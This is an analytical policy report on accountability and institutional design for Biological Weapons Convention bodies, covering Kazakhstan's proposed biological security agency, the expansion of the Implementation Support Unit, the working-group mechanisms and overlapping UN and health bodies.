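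The North Korea panel had the more modest job of helping a Council committee monitor sanctions on the country's weapons programmes. The Secretary-General appointed its members, up to eight experts. They could not inspect anything inside North Korea. They worked from shipping records, satellite images and information from governments, and reported on illegal transfers of oil and coal at sea. Their last full report covered 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion.

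The Council renewed the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea every year until March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal after failing to get an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. By then the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with arms, which the sanctions forbid. The sanctions are still in force, but no UN panel monitors them. In October 2024 eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but it answers only to those governments, and states that distrust them can easily dismiss its reports.

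If a body's mandate has an expiry date, any permanent member can end the body by voting against renewal, as Russia did in both cases and again with the Iran panel in September 2026. If the mandate is open-ended, any permanent member can keep the body alive by vetoing any attempt to close it. An open-ended mandate is therefore better for the body, but it does not guarantee that the body can work. The Council's 1540 Committee oversees a 2004 resolution that requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Switzerland complained that one permanent member's objection had kept the committee from deciding on one part of its work for 15 months.

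A biological agency would probably fare worse than these bodies did. Russia and the United States each accuse the other of breaching the BWC, so at least two states with a veto would have a direct interest in its findings.

### The OPCW takes over attribution

After the Syria mechanism closed, no international body could say who was responsible for a chemical attack there. Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the conference of all member states voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Under the CWC's rules, which exclude abstentions from the count, the proposal needed 71 votes.

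Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the decision went beyond the treaty. Supporters replied that the CWC lets the conference act to promote the treaty's purpose, and that naming those who break the ban serves that purpose. Russia lost again in November, when members voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget that funded the new team. The team's first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force and led to the suspension of Syria's rights a year later.

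A treaty organization can thus take over work the Council has abandoned, if it already has staff and laboratories and can decide by a vote. The BWC's parties have no inspectors or laboratories of their own and decide by consensus, so they could not have done what the OPCW's members did.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

The BWC's own route to the Council has had only one real test. Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. Russia began with consultations under Article V. The parties met in August and September 2022, heard Russia's questions and the two governments' answers, and reached no consensus on the outcome. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2024), Russia then lodged a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI on 24 October. It asked the Council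 to set up a commission to investigate.

The commission would have consisted of the Council's members, including the accuser and one of the accused. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the claim. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The draft would have failed even without the vetoes, because it needed nine votes in favour.

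The vote provided little information about the laboratories. Most of the abstaining governments were unconvinced by Russia's evidence, but they had no independent report to compare it with. An agency could have produced one if it did not first need the Council's permission to investigate, but Kazakhstan's original plan might have required that permission.

### The objections to Kazakhstan's plan

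Kazakhstan heard the objection to Security Council accountability as early as April 2022, when it held a conference in Geneva with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains officials and hosts diplomatic talks. Experts came from Russia, China, the United States and several European countries, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Geneva Hosted an International Conference on International Agency for Biological Safety* (2022). Kazakhstan's summary of the discussion (2022) recorded the view that some countries would find accountability to the Council difficult, because the BWC's own parties should control the agency. Participants recommended an autonomous institution with its own decision-making bodies and budget. UN organs would receive some form of report but would not interfere in the institution's work.

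Two years later Kazakhstan took the idea to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It sponsored a resolution with Kiribati and Saudi Arabia, also on behalf of Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The resolution gives the Security Council no role. It encourages the BWC working group to consider further measures, "including the possibility of an international agency for biological security and other institutional arrangements". The agency's name changed from "safety" to "security" during the negotiations because other governments preferred "security".

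The full Assembly later adopted the text without a vote, the UN reported, as the committee had done on 4 November 2024. At the committee's meeting that day, several governments explained what they were and were not agreeing to:

- The EU (2024) said it would be premature to endorse one solution before the working group had finished, and asked for the group to be free from outside pressure and parallel processes.
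- In the United States' *Explanation of Vote Before the Vote* (2024), Ambassador Bruce Turner objected to both scope and governance. As he read the 2020 proposal, the agency would oversee all international health and peaceful biological work. The United States wanted a "self-governing organization" with a mandate distinct from those of the health agencies.
- Switzerland's *Explanation of vote under the Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Cluster* (2024) was the shortest statement. It supported stronger institutions but insisted that states create them within the BWC and through the working group.
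- Singapore (2024) supported a technical agency in principle, and wanted it to investigate possible violations without undue interference. The BWC's parties should oversee it, on the model of the IAEA and the OPCW, which also keep the UN informed.

The EU and Switzerland were defending a negotiating process and could accept almost any agency that came out of it. The United States and Singapore instead cared about who would run the agency, and each described something incompatible with supervision by the Security Council. The United States did not want an agency supervised by the Council even though it would have had a veto over it.

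The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2025) makes the fair point that the four were responding to an early version of the proposal, which Kazakhstan had been revising since 2023. It also concludes from the lack of a vote that all states have accepted the need for an international organization, which is less convincing. The states agreed only that a working group should consider the possibility of one, and the EU said explicitly that this did not commit it to anything.

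### What the draft statute changed

Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)*, published on 28 November 2024, acknowledged the concern about the Security Council and offered a body that would report to the UN "just like the OPCW and the IAEA". In a marginal comment on The Trench's copy of the paper, Jean Pascal Zanders, the author of The Trench, points out that Russia and the United States had themselves wanted the OPCW to be independent of the Council.

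Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute* (2024) contains the legal text and answers most of the accountability questions that the 2021 note left open.

| | 2021 concept note | 2024 draft statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | No answer | The conference of member states, on the executive council's recommendation |
| Who gives instructions | Unclear; the agency is "accountable" to the Security Council | The conference and the executive council |
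| Who pays | Member states | Member states; donors |
| Who receives the reports | The Security Council and the General Assembly | The conference; the General Assembly every year; the Security Council "when appropriate" |
| Who can change or end the mandate | No answer | All member states together, by ratifying an amendment |

The conference (Article IX) is the principal organ, as in the OPCW, and all member states meet there every year with one vote each. It adopts the budget, elects the executive council, appoints the director-general and reviews compliance with the BWC. It should decide matters of substance "as far as possible by consensus". The CWC has similar wording but allows a two-thirds vote to decide if consensus fails. The draft has no such rule, so it is unclear whether one state could block a budget, an appointment or a finding against itself.

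Kazakhstan told the OPCW's conference in 2024 that it wanted to give the BWC an institution like the OPCW, and regretted that the OPCW's members now found consensus so hard to reach. But the OPCW could attribute attacks in Syria only because its members were willing to vote instead of waiting for consensus. A biological agency that required consensus would have the form of oversight Singapore prefers, but it could not make contested decisions.

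Article X of the draft, on the executive council, leaves the number of seats blank and distributes them by region. Members serve for two years and cannot return for ten years. If the ten years run from the end of a term, each state can sit for at most two years in every twelve, so the council can have no more than one seat for every six members. That would allow at most 31 seats if all 189 parties to the BWC joined, and at most ten if the agency had 65 members.

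Small states would get a turn on the council, which they may never get on the IAEA's Board. But the draft reserves no seats for states with large biotechnology industries, and the United States and China would each be off the council for ten years out of twelve. Both countries would surely object, since the IAEA and the OPCW each provide seats for the states with the most to inspect. The council would also write its own voting rules, subject to the conference's approval, so the majority it would need to act is not yet settled.

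Under Article XI of the draft, the conference appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government and answer only to the conference and the executive council. These terms closely follow the OPCW's. As at the OPCW, there is no provision on dismissal, an omission that led to José Bustani losing his job there. If the conference had to act by consensus, a director-general would be hard to remove and hard to appoint.

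Under Article XI, paragraph 54 of the draft, the secretariat sends the annual report to the General Assembly once the conference has adopted it. It also sends "any other report, when appropriate, to the United Nations Security Council", but the draft does not specify who decides when this is appropriate. The concept paper suggests that the Security Council should receive reports that raise issues of international peace and security, but any serious suspicion of a biological weapon would raise such issues.

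Unlike the IAEA Statute and the CWC, the Kazakh draft does not require the agency to refer any case to the Security Council. The agency's executive council can only inform member states and bring a case to the conference, and the draft gives the conference no express power to suspend a violator or recommend measures against it. Kazakhstan has removed the Security Council as the body the agency ultimately answers to, but has given member states few powers to act in its place. Copying Article XII of the CWC would be a fairly easy fix, if states could agree to it.

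Under Article IV of the statute, a member that believes a violation has endangered it could ask the others for help through the agency without waiting for the Security Council or proving the violation. This is probably the statute's most useful clause, because neither a veto nor a long argument about evidence could stop members from sending medicines. But it creates no duty to respond, so each government would decide for itself whether to help.

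The clause might also make governments more willing to ask for help. The Trench reports that participants in exercises between 2016 and 2019 hesitated to invoke Article VII of the BWC because doing so means accusing someone of a violation and could escalate a conflict. A request to a technical agency may seem less drastic, though the draft still ties such a request to an alleged breach.

**Verification and amendment (Articles II and XV).** The agency could not verify anything until the BWC's parties adopted a verification annex. Until then, the secretariat would only plan and prepare. Kazakhstan defends this sequence by citing the IAEA, which existed for more than a decade before the NPT gave it the task of inspecting most of the world. According to the concept paper, the parties would revise the statute once they agree on verification. But amendments would take effect only after every member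 ratified them, so a single member could delay the verification powers that justify the agency's existence.

### If only some states join

The statute would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. No particular state would have to be among the 65, whereas the BWC could not enter into force until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it.

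Kazakhstan took its figures for entry into force from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which also needed 65 ratifications. This worked well for the CWC, since the United States ratified it four days before it took effect in April 1997 and Russia followed that November. By contrast, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. A low threshold prevents a few governments from blocking the agency, but it also allows the agency to open without them as members.

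Sixty-five is about a third of the BWC's 189 parties. The other 124 would keep their duties under the BWC but have none under the statute, since a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. The agency's conference would "oversee the implementation" of the BWC, and so would the review conference of all 189 parties. If the two conferences disagreed on whether certain research was permitted, neither could overrule the other. According to Kazakhstan's summary, participants at the 2022 Geneva conference had warned of two such parallel processes with different members, obligations and accountability.

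Non-members would also have a say over the agency. The verification annex needs the approval of the BWC's parties, who by custom decide by consensus, so a government that had refused to join or pay could still stop the agency from inspecting its members. Members would ask the UN to give the agency work that the ISU now does for all the parties, and the 124 parties that had not joined might reasonably resist this.

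An agency that only some states had joined would help states that want to refute accusations, but it would do little about a state that was hiding a violation. If Ukraine had belonged to such an agency in 2022 and Russia and the United States had not, Ukraine could have invited inspectors into its laboratories and published their findings. The Security Council members that abstained would then have had more evidence than they did. But the inspectors would have had no right to visit laboratories in the United States, and Russia could have dismissed their report because it had never joined the agency.

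The rules on who may join are also inconsistent. The preamble describes the members as parties to the BWC, and only those parties may sign. Yet Article XX lets "any State" that has not signed join later. Read literally, it would allow a government that had never accepted the ban on biological weapons to vote on whether others were complying with it. This looks like a drafting slip that a few words would correct.

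### Kazakhstan's position in 2025 and 2026

Kazakhstan has kept promoting the agency but has not publicly returned to the idea that it would answer to the Council. It held a seminar on the proposal in Almaty in October 2025. In February 2026 its first deputy foreign minister, Yerzhan Ashikbayev, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the BWC needed verification and institutional mechanisms as well as the agency, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan presents human rights and disarmament priorities at key UN forums* (2026). In May, Kazakh and Russian officials discussed how to promote the agency, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026). The foreign minister, Mukhtar Tileuberdi, raised it again at the General Assembly in September.

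On 10 November 2026 Tileuberdi asked partners at a collective security forum in Moscow to help create the agency. He said that Kazakhstan planned to establish it on the basis of the BWC, according to ПРАЙМ's *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026). Russian interest could help the proposal, because Russia can block consensus in the working group, but it could also make Western governments warier. Nothing in the reports of these meetings indicates that Russia has accepted the draft statute.

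The more immediate difficulty is that the BWC's parties have been negotiating smaller mechanisms rather than a whole agency. In October 2025 the working group's chair proposed one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, each with its own detailed rules. Switzerland (2025) welcomed them as a first step towards repairing the treaty's institutions, but called the lack of effective verification the treaty's most obvious deficit. The Trench expects this piecemeal work to continue past the 2027 review conference and probably past the one after it. A finished statute with 24 articles may be too detailed for states that have yet to agree on what the agency should do. The Trench advises Kazakhstan to use the proposal to test ideas instead, by commissioning studies of particular design problems and circulating them as technical reports, much as Canada did during the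 CWC negotiations.

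## The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit: expand it, add to it or replace it

The BWC's only permanent institution is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), an office in Geneva with four full-time posts. The treaty's parties could give the ISU more staff and more work, attach new committees to the treaty for it to serve, or move its work into an agency like the one Kazakhstan wants. Since 2023 the working group on strengthening the treaty has concentrated on staff and committees and has left the agency for later.

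### What the unit does and who it answers to

The 2006 review conference created the ISU with three full-time staff. The 2022 conference added a fourth post, but only until 2027. The OPCW, by comparison, employs several hundred people.

The ISU organizes the treaty's meetings and collects confidence-building measures, which are voluntary yearly declarations by states on subjects such as their laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. It runs a database where states can offer or request help with peaceful biology. It also carries out projects for donors. The United States helped fund a workshop and an exercise that the ISU held in May and July 2026 on helping victims of a biological attack, according to UNODA's programme for the working group's August session. Five governments and the EU paid for the ISU to bring 33 experts from developing countries to that session.

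The unit answers to both the UN and the treaty's states parties. It is part of UNODA, so its staff are UN employees. The UN hires and manages them, its financial rules apply to their spending, and they may not take instructions from any single government. But the states parties decide what the unit does. They set its mandate at the review conference, pay for it through assessed contributions and receive a written report from it every year. They do not seem to spend long on that report. The programme of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) scheduled it for the last afternoon or morning of a three-day meeting, as the ninth of twelve agenda items.

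This arrangement works fairly well for a small secretariat. The states parties could not vote out the head of the ISU, as the OPCW's members did José Bustani, because the UN employs the head. But it gives the ISU a very narrow mandate. The ISU may not inspect a laboratory, investigate an accusation, judge whether a state complies with the treaty or even assess whether the declarations it collects are true. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022, the ISU could service the meeting at which they argued but could not investigate the accusation.

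### Enlarging the unit

The proposals for the ISU are in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair, Frederico Meyer, circulated on 1 October 2025. Delegations have revised it many times since. The ISU issued Rev.7 on 27 August 2026, so some of the wording and numbers in the October text may have changed.

Under the October draft, the fourth post would become permanent and the ISU would gain three more, for a total of seven. Another part of the draft approves three posts for scientific advice. If these are the same three, the ISU would get nobody new to handle cooperation projects, but if they are extra, the total would be ten. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February delegations accepted the paragraph on expanding the ISU but left the staff numbers blank until they knew what else they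 were adopting.

The new staff would not be short of work. The ISU would:

- train officials who prepare their country's declarations, and set up a network of experts to help them;
- keep a register of mobile laboratories, response teams and equipment that states could send after an attack;
- run a platform for lessons from voluntary transparency exercises, such as visits to laboratories;
- merge its databases into one portal;
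- help states write the national laws the treaty requires.

Seven people would struggle to do all this well while also serving the new committees, and several of the tasks depend on voluntary contributions that may not arrive.

A less noticed change in the October draft is that the ISU would continue until the states parties decided otherwise, though each review conference would still examine its mandate and performance. The parties have so far renewed the mandate for about five years at a time, and the current one runs to 2027. Because they decide by consensus, any one party can now end the unit by refusing to renew it, whereas under the draft a single objection would be enough to keep it open. The Security Council faced the same choice between a fixed and an open-ended term for its inspection bodies, but only five states had a veto there.

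Enlarging the ISU is easiest because it needs no new treaty and covers all 189 parties at once. It would improve states' declarations and make help for them better organized. But the ISU would still have no authority to tell states whether anyone was breaking the ban.

### A mechanism for cooperation

The 2022 review conference asked the working group to design two mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for scientific advice. In August 2026, delegations reordered paragraphs so that the decisions founding the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which CBW Events took as a sign that governments link the mechanisms closely in political terms.

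The cooperation mechanism would put Article X, the promise to share peaceful biology, into practice. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, point out that without institutional support each state party has been left to interpret for itself what the article requires. Under the October draft, a project would go through these steps:

1. A state, or a group of states, submits a proposal. The ISU advises on its design and asks other organizations whether it duplicates their work.
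2. A Steering Group of 20 states selects projects and recommends a yearly programme. A member whose country has submitted a proposal should stay out of the discussion of it.
3. An Advisory Group of all states parties approves the programme as a single package.
4. The ISU pays for the projects from a voluntary trust fund and monitors them.
5. The Steering Group reports to the annual meeting of states parties, and every five years to the review conference.

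Despite its name, the Advisory Group makes the decisions, and the Steering Group's role is to advise. The Advisory Group is the annual meeting of states parties, which would sit under that name for up to one day.

The package rule is sensible because a government that objected to a project in a rival's country would have to hold up everyone else's projects too. That makes objecting more embarrassing, though still possible.

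The ISU's double line of accountability would matter more here than it does now, because the unit would have to follow both the Steering Group's decisions and the UN's financial rules when spending the money. UNODA would host the fund and sign an agreement with each government that received help. If the Steering Group chose a project that the UN's rules did not allow, the rules would presumably take precedence, because the UN would legally hold the money.

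### A mechanism for scientific advice

States parties currently get much of their scientific advice from whoever organizes an event during a meeting. On 20 August 2026, for example, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief delegates on what their systems could do in biology, at a session organized by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Such briefings may be very good, but the hosts choose the subject and speakers, and nobody has to produce an agreed assessment afterwards.

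The proposed mechanism has two standing bodies, a Review Group and a Reporting Committee. Every state party could send one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics states had assigned. The review conference would choose up to 25 members for the Reporting Committee from the states' nominees. Members could come from universities, research institutes, industry or the armed forces, but would serve as individuals. The Committee would turn the Review Group's work into findings and recommendations.

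For a narrow technical question, states could also approve a temporary group of up to 15 experts. In February delegations agreed that such a group would need 60 days' notice to meet, but that its members could accept shorter notice so that it could deal with urgent matters.

The combination gives every country a place and leaves the drafting to a group small enough to do it. The weak point is how the 25 would be chosen. Delegates asked in February what would happen if the review conference could not agree on them. In August they discussed what to do about an expert who hid a conflict of interest, and whether the nominating state would share the blame. They settled neither question. But neither body would have authority over policy, so a badly chosen committee would do less damage than a badly chosen inspectorate.

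### A group to discuss verification

Another working group, open to all states parties and deciding by consensus, would deal with verification. The October draft has it meeting for a suggested 20 days a year, compared with the current group's 15. The new group's subjects would include inspections, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate accusations, and whether to create an agency.

This group would negotiate about verification but could not verify anything itself. It would report to the 2032 review conference unless states called a special conference sooner. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to find parts of their decisions that the next review conference, in 2027, could put into effect at once, to avoid starting another process that would have to wait until 2032.

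Delegations agreed on almost all of the list of subjects that month, after the Dutch facilitator borrowed wording from Article I of the treaty. The United States had questioned references to legally binding measures, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all parties.

### Where the reporting lines lead

The table follows the October 2025 draft, with the August 2026 compromise on scientific reports.

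| Body | Who sits on it | Who chooses them | Who receives its reports | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISU | UN staff | The UN | All states parties, every year | The states parties |
| Cooperation Steering Group | 20 states | The review conference | The annual meeting; the review conference | The review conference |
| Cooperation Advisory Group | All states parties | Open to all | In dispute | The review conference |
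| Science Review Group | One expert per state party | Each state party | All states parties, every year; the review conference, every five years | The review conference |
| Science Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | The review conference | The states parties, apparently through the Review Group | The review conference |
| Verification group | All states parties | Open to all | The 2032 review conference or a special conference; the annual meeting gets updates | Closes when it has reported |

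Almost every line of accountability leads to a conference that meets once every five years and decides by consensus. Both mechanisms would also need that conference to renew them. The ISU would therefore become harder to close, but the committees it served would still be easy to close. Because governments see the mechanisms as a pair, a state that disliked the scientific reports could threaten to end cooperation, or the other way round.

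### The dispute over consensus

Meyer opened the August session by setting aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting, because governments disagreed too much on both.

Much of the argument about consensus is over a phrase in the draft, which had the review conference choosing broad themes for the scientific bodies "by consensus". Several delegates wanted to delete the phrase on the grounds that a working group should not tell a review conference how to decide. Others wanted to keep it. Review conferences already decide by consensus by custom, but writing the phrase into the founding texts would make it a rule that later conferences would find hard to drop.

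The United Nations' automatic transcript of the session's last meeting shows how this can delay even a compromise. Pakistan presented a compromise paragraph on the scientific mechanism. Russia asked for square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all of it because it saw the whole paragraph as linked to the principle of consensus. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus" as well. Russia replied that it would rather return to the chair's original text, and Pakistan withdrew its paragraph from the next version of the draft. Delegates had accepted two other paragraphs a few minutes earlier, but only because they excluded the words "by consensus" from what they were accepting.

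Those who want consensus everywhere reasonably worry that a majority on the Steering Group could direct money to its friends, and that a majority of experts could endorse a finding aimed at one country. But under consensus, a single expert who takes orders from their government could suppress an inconvenient finding. The October draft partly addresses both concerns by having the scientific bodies adopt reports by consensus but include minority views. An expert who disagreed could then say so in the report and would have less excuse to block it. The draft is inconsistent about the Steering Group: its main text has the group working by consensus, but the group's terms of reference require only "every effort" to reach it. The difference would matter if the 20 members could not agree on a project.

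CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States was at least as active in objecting. It opposed money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, wanted to delete a reference to Chinese-sponsored guidelines for scientists, and was the only delegation that would not accept new wording on the selection of experts. Governments that now complain about the consensus rule may later benefit from it.

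### The powers of the annual meeting

Under the October draft, the annual meeting of states parties would approve the cooperation programme, appoint the chair of the scientific mechanism, assign topics within the review conference's themes and decide on budgets. Some governments support this, while others would leave some of these functions to other processes.

If the annual meeting loses these powers, the two mechanisms would answer to all the parties only once every five years. In between, the Steering Group and the scientific committee would largely supervise themselves, with help from the ISU. A government without a seat on either would have little chance to object.

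The 2022 review conference authorized annual three-day meetings only for 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Unless the next review conference renews them, the two mechanisms will lack the body meant to supervise them. If it renews them at the same length, the cooperation programme could take up a third of the meeting time.

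States also disagree about what the Advisory Group may report. India and Norway drafted text under which the group would discuss opportunities for and obstacles to cooperation, then produce a factual report. Developing countries have long wanted a place to bring up restrictions on trade in biological equipment, and some exporting countries worry about what such a forum would conclude. Under the draft on the last afternoon, the group "should" report. The United States and Germany wanted "may", which would make reporting optional, and Iran wanted "will", which would make it obligatory. France suggested keeping all three words in the text for the time being.

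### Who receives the scientific reports

The August session did produce a compromise on scientific reports. Some delegations wanted a report every year, in time for states to use it, while others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider reports. On 19 August a small group led by Pakistan proposed that the Review Group report to states parties annually and that the review conference receive a compilation covering five years. The full meeting accepted the three paragraphs involved.

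This is better than a report every five years, because advice on the AI-designed viruses Meyer had mentioned that week would be out of date long before it reached a review conference.

But the compromise still doesn't make clear what happens to an annual report. It goes to "states parties", which could mean that the annual meeting debates it or only that the ISU emails it to 189 governments. The compromise also appears to shift some control over the advice. In the October draft, the Reporting Committee of 25 independent members produced the yearly findings and presented them to the annual meeting together with the Review Group's work. Under the newer wording, reporting goes "through the Review Group", where every state may have an expert. This will reassure governments that feared being surprised by the Committee, but it may also make the reports blander.

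### Moving the work into a new agency

Kazakhstan's draft statute for its agency, the IABS, deals most directly with the ISU. Under one clause, the agency's members would ask the UN to hand over the files, money and staff for confidence-building measures. This would keep two offices from collecting the same declarations and let the agency start with experienced staff.

However, none of these belong to the agency's members alone. All the BWC's parties created the ISU and pay for it, so they would have to approve the transfer by consensus. If only 65 states had joined the agency and the UN agreed to their request, the other 124 parties would either send their declarations to an organization they had not joined or ask the UN to keep a second collection.

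The files are sensitive because some states allow only other parties to the BWC to read their declarations. Unless Kazakhstan corrects the slip in its membership rules, a state outside the BWC could join the agency and might then see those declarations. The staff would also be hard to divide. The ISU would still have meetings to run, and in an office of four, the person who handles declarations probably helps to run them.

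These problems would mostly disappear if every BWC party joined the agency, or if the review conference created it and arranged the transfer itself. Under the October draft, the ISU would continue until states parties decided otherwise as part of strengthening the treaty's institutions, and the draft mentions a new organization or agency as one way to strengthen them. Governments can therefore enlarge the unit now without ruling out an agency later.

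Jean Pascal Zanders of The Trench thinks states will eventually have to combine the working group's mechanisms into a single institution. He describes the group's method as modular, with each mechanism getting its own mandate, procedures and tools. Combining them would mean aligning their rules and, where appropriate, transferring their powers to the new organization's decision-making bodies. A permanent technical secretariat could then prepare decisions in consultation with governments, instead of leaving everything to large meetings held months apart.

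There are already signs of the problem he describes. The Steering Group and the scientific bodies would have different members, terms and calendars. The October draft has to instruct the Steering Group to coordinate with the scientific mechanism, because nobody below the annual meeting would be in charge of both.

Still, "have to" is too strong if states only ever agree on cooperation and scientific advice. Both mechanisms would already use the ISU as their secretariat and answer to the annual meeting, and such untidy arrangements can last for decades. Merging them would also reopen the bargain between governments that mainly want cooperation and those that mainly want scientific advice.

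Zanders would be right if states agreed to verify the ban. Inspectors need someone with the authority to send them, rules for handling confidential material, and a governing body that can receive a finding against a state. Neither mechanism provides any of these, and it would be strange to give the job to an office inside UNODA that the parties have forbidden to judge anything. Verification would therefore need an organization, and it would make little sense to leave the two mechanisms outside it.

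### What remains for December 2026

The working group had hoped to finish in December 2025. CBW Events reports that when that session ended, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of it. The agreed share was roughly 70 per cent by February and, counting text accepted only in informal talks, 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session.

The result is further off than these figures suggest, because the remaining text contains the main disputes about power. The agreed text could still change too. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the 20 August meeting, Meyer reminds delegates that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and says he has "no doubt" that some of them will reopen accepted paragraphs in December.

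The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would make the decisions. Even if the December talks succeeded completely, there would be no new body or ISU post until 2027, unless states called a special conference earlier.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, was hopeful about December but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A few delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice because investigations of alleged use, and the scientific advice to support them, would fit there. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states would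 not have to balance one mechanism against another, but developing countries would also gain much less from it.

The 2027 conference will have to decide what to do about the ISU whatever happens to the larger plans, because the unit's mandate and its fourth post both expire that year.

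## Overlap with health and investigation bodies in biology

Whatever the BWC's parties decide about the ISU, a new biological agency would enter a field where several organizations already work. Their roles are easiest to see by following a single outbreak.

Suppose cattle and farm workers near the border with a hostile state fall ill with a severe fever never before recorded in the region. A laboratory in the same district studies related viruses. The outbreak could be natural, an accident or an attack, and for the first few weeks nobody can tell which.

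WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body founded in 1924, would be involved from the start. Other bodies would be involved only if someone suspected a weapon.

| Stage | Who has a mandate | Legal basis | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | WHO; WOAH; FAO | International Health Regulations; WOAH's founding agreement and animal health codes; FAO's constitution | Useful redundancy |
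| Response | WHO; WOAH and FAO for animals; the Security Council if the outbreak threatens peace | The same texts; the UN Charter | Useful redundancy |
| Origin | WHO, but not for deliberate release | WHO's constitution and the resolutions of its member states | Gap |
| Alleged use | The UN Secretary-General; the OPCW for toxins; the Security Council | General Assembly Resolution 42/37 C; the CWC; Article VI of the BWC | Useful redundancy, with a risk of duplication |
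| Attribution | The Secretary-General, if the mission's mandate includes it; the OPCW for some toxin cases; the Security Council | The same texts | Gap for bacteria and viruses |
| Assistance | WHO; the OPCW for toxins; the BWC's parties | International Health Regulations; Article X of the CWC; Article VII of the BWC | Gap if the Security Council delays |

### Detection and response

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, would require the government to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the fever might become an international emergency, whatever its cause. WOAH's members must also report certain animal diseases, and FAO helps countries control them.

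Having three organizations work on the same disease can be useful, even if it looks wasteful, because a vet may notice the disease before a doctor does. The organizations can also pool what they know, as FAO, WHO and WOAH (2026) did in May in a joint assessment of the risk that H5 bird flu poses to people.

Regional bodies can also declare emergencies. WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak on 17 May 2026, and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared a continental one the next day, according to ECDC's *Communicable disease threats report week 23 2026* (2026). A second declaration has little downside and could matter a lot if politics ever delayed the first.

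The Security Council rarely gets involved in disease outbreaks, but in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. According to *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024), the outbreak led to the first UN emergency mission for a disease, with WHO leading on health.

### The question of origin

WHO can study where an outbreak came from, but only with the help of the country concerned. Its member states asked it to look into the origins of the COVID-19 virus, and a joint team of international and Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021. That July WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO).

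SAGO reported in June 2025 that it had not received much of the information it needed. MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) lists what WHO wanted from China: hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety at the city's laboratories. WHO could not compel China to provide it. SAGO continues as an advisory group, and in April 2026 WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) proposed 24 members for 2026–2028.

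WHO also published a framework in 2024 to guide countries' own studies of outbreak origins. It has a section on laboratory safety and security, but Jakob and colleagues point out that it expressly leaves out deliberate release.

In the example, WHO could help examine the farms and, if the government agreed, the laboratory. Investigators might then find cases at the wrong time of year, in unexpected places or in unusual age groups, which can suggest an attack but not prove one. A genetically modified virus would not be proof either, since it could have escaped from legitimate research. Unless a government made a formal accusation, no international body would clearly be responsible for following up these clues.

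### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

If a government does make the accusation, it can use the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons. The General Assembly established this in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes it as the only international mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons. An investigation goes through these steps:

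1. Any UN member state reports a suspected attack to the Secretary-General, with evidence. It need not be the victim.
2. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours whether to investigate, and can consult experts first. Weak evidence or danger to the team would justify a refusal.
3. The Secretary-General chooses a team, alerts three laboratories and negotiates access with the host country. The team should leave within 48 hours of the decision.
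4. The team collects samples and interviews victims, witnesses and officials.
5. Two laboratories analyse the samples. The third can settle a disagreement between them.
6. The Secretary-General reports the results to all UN member states.

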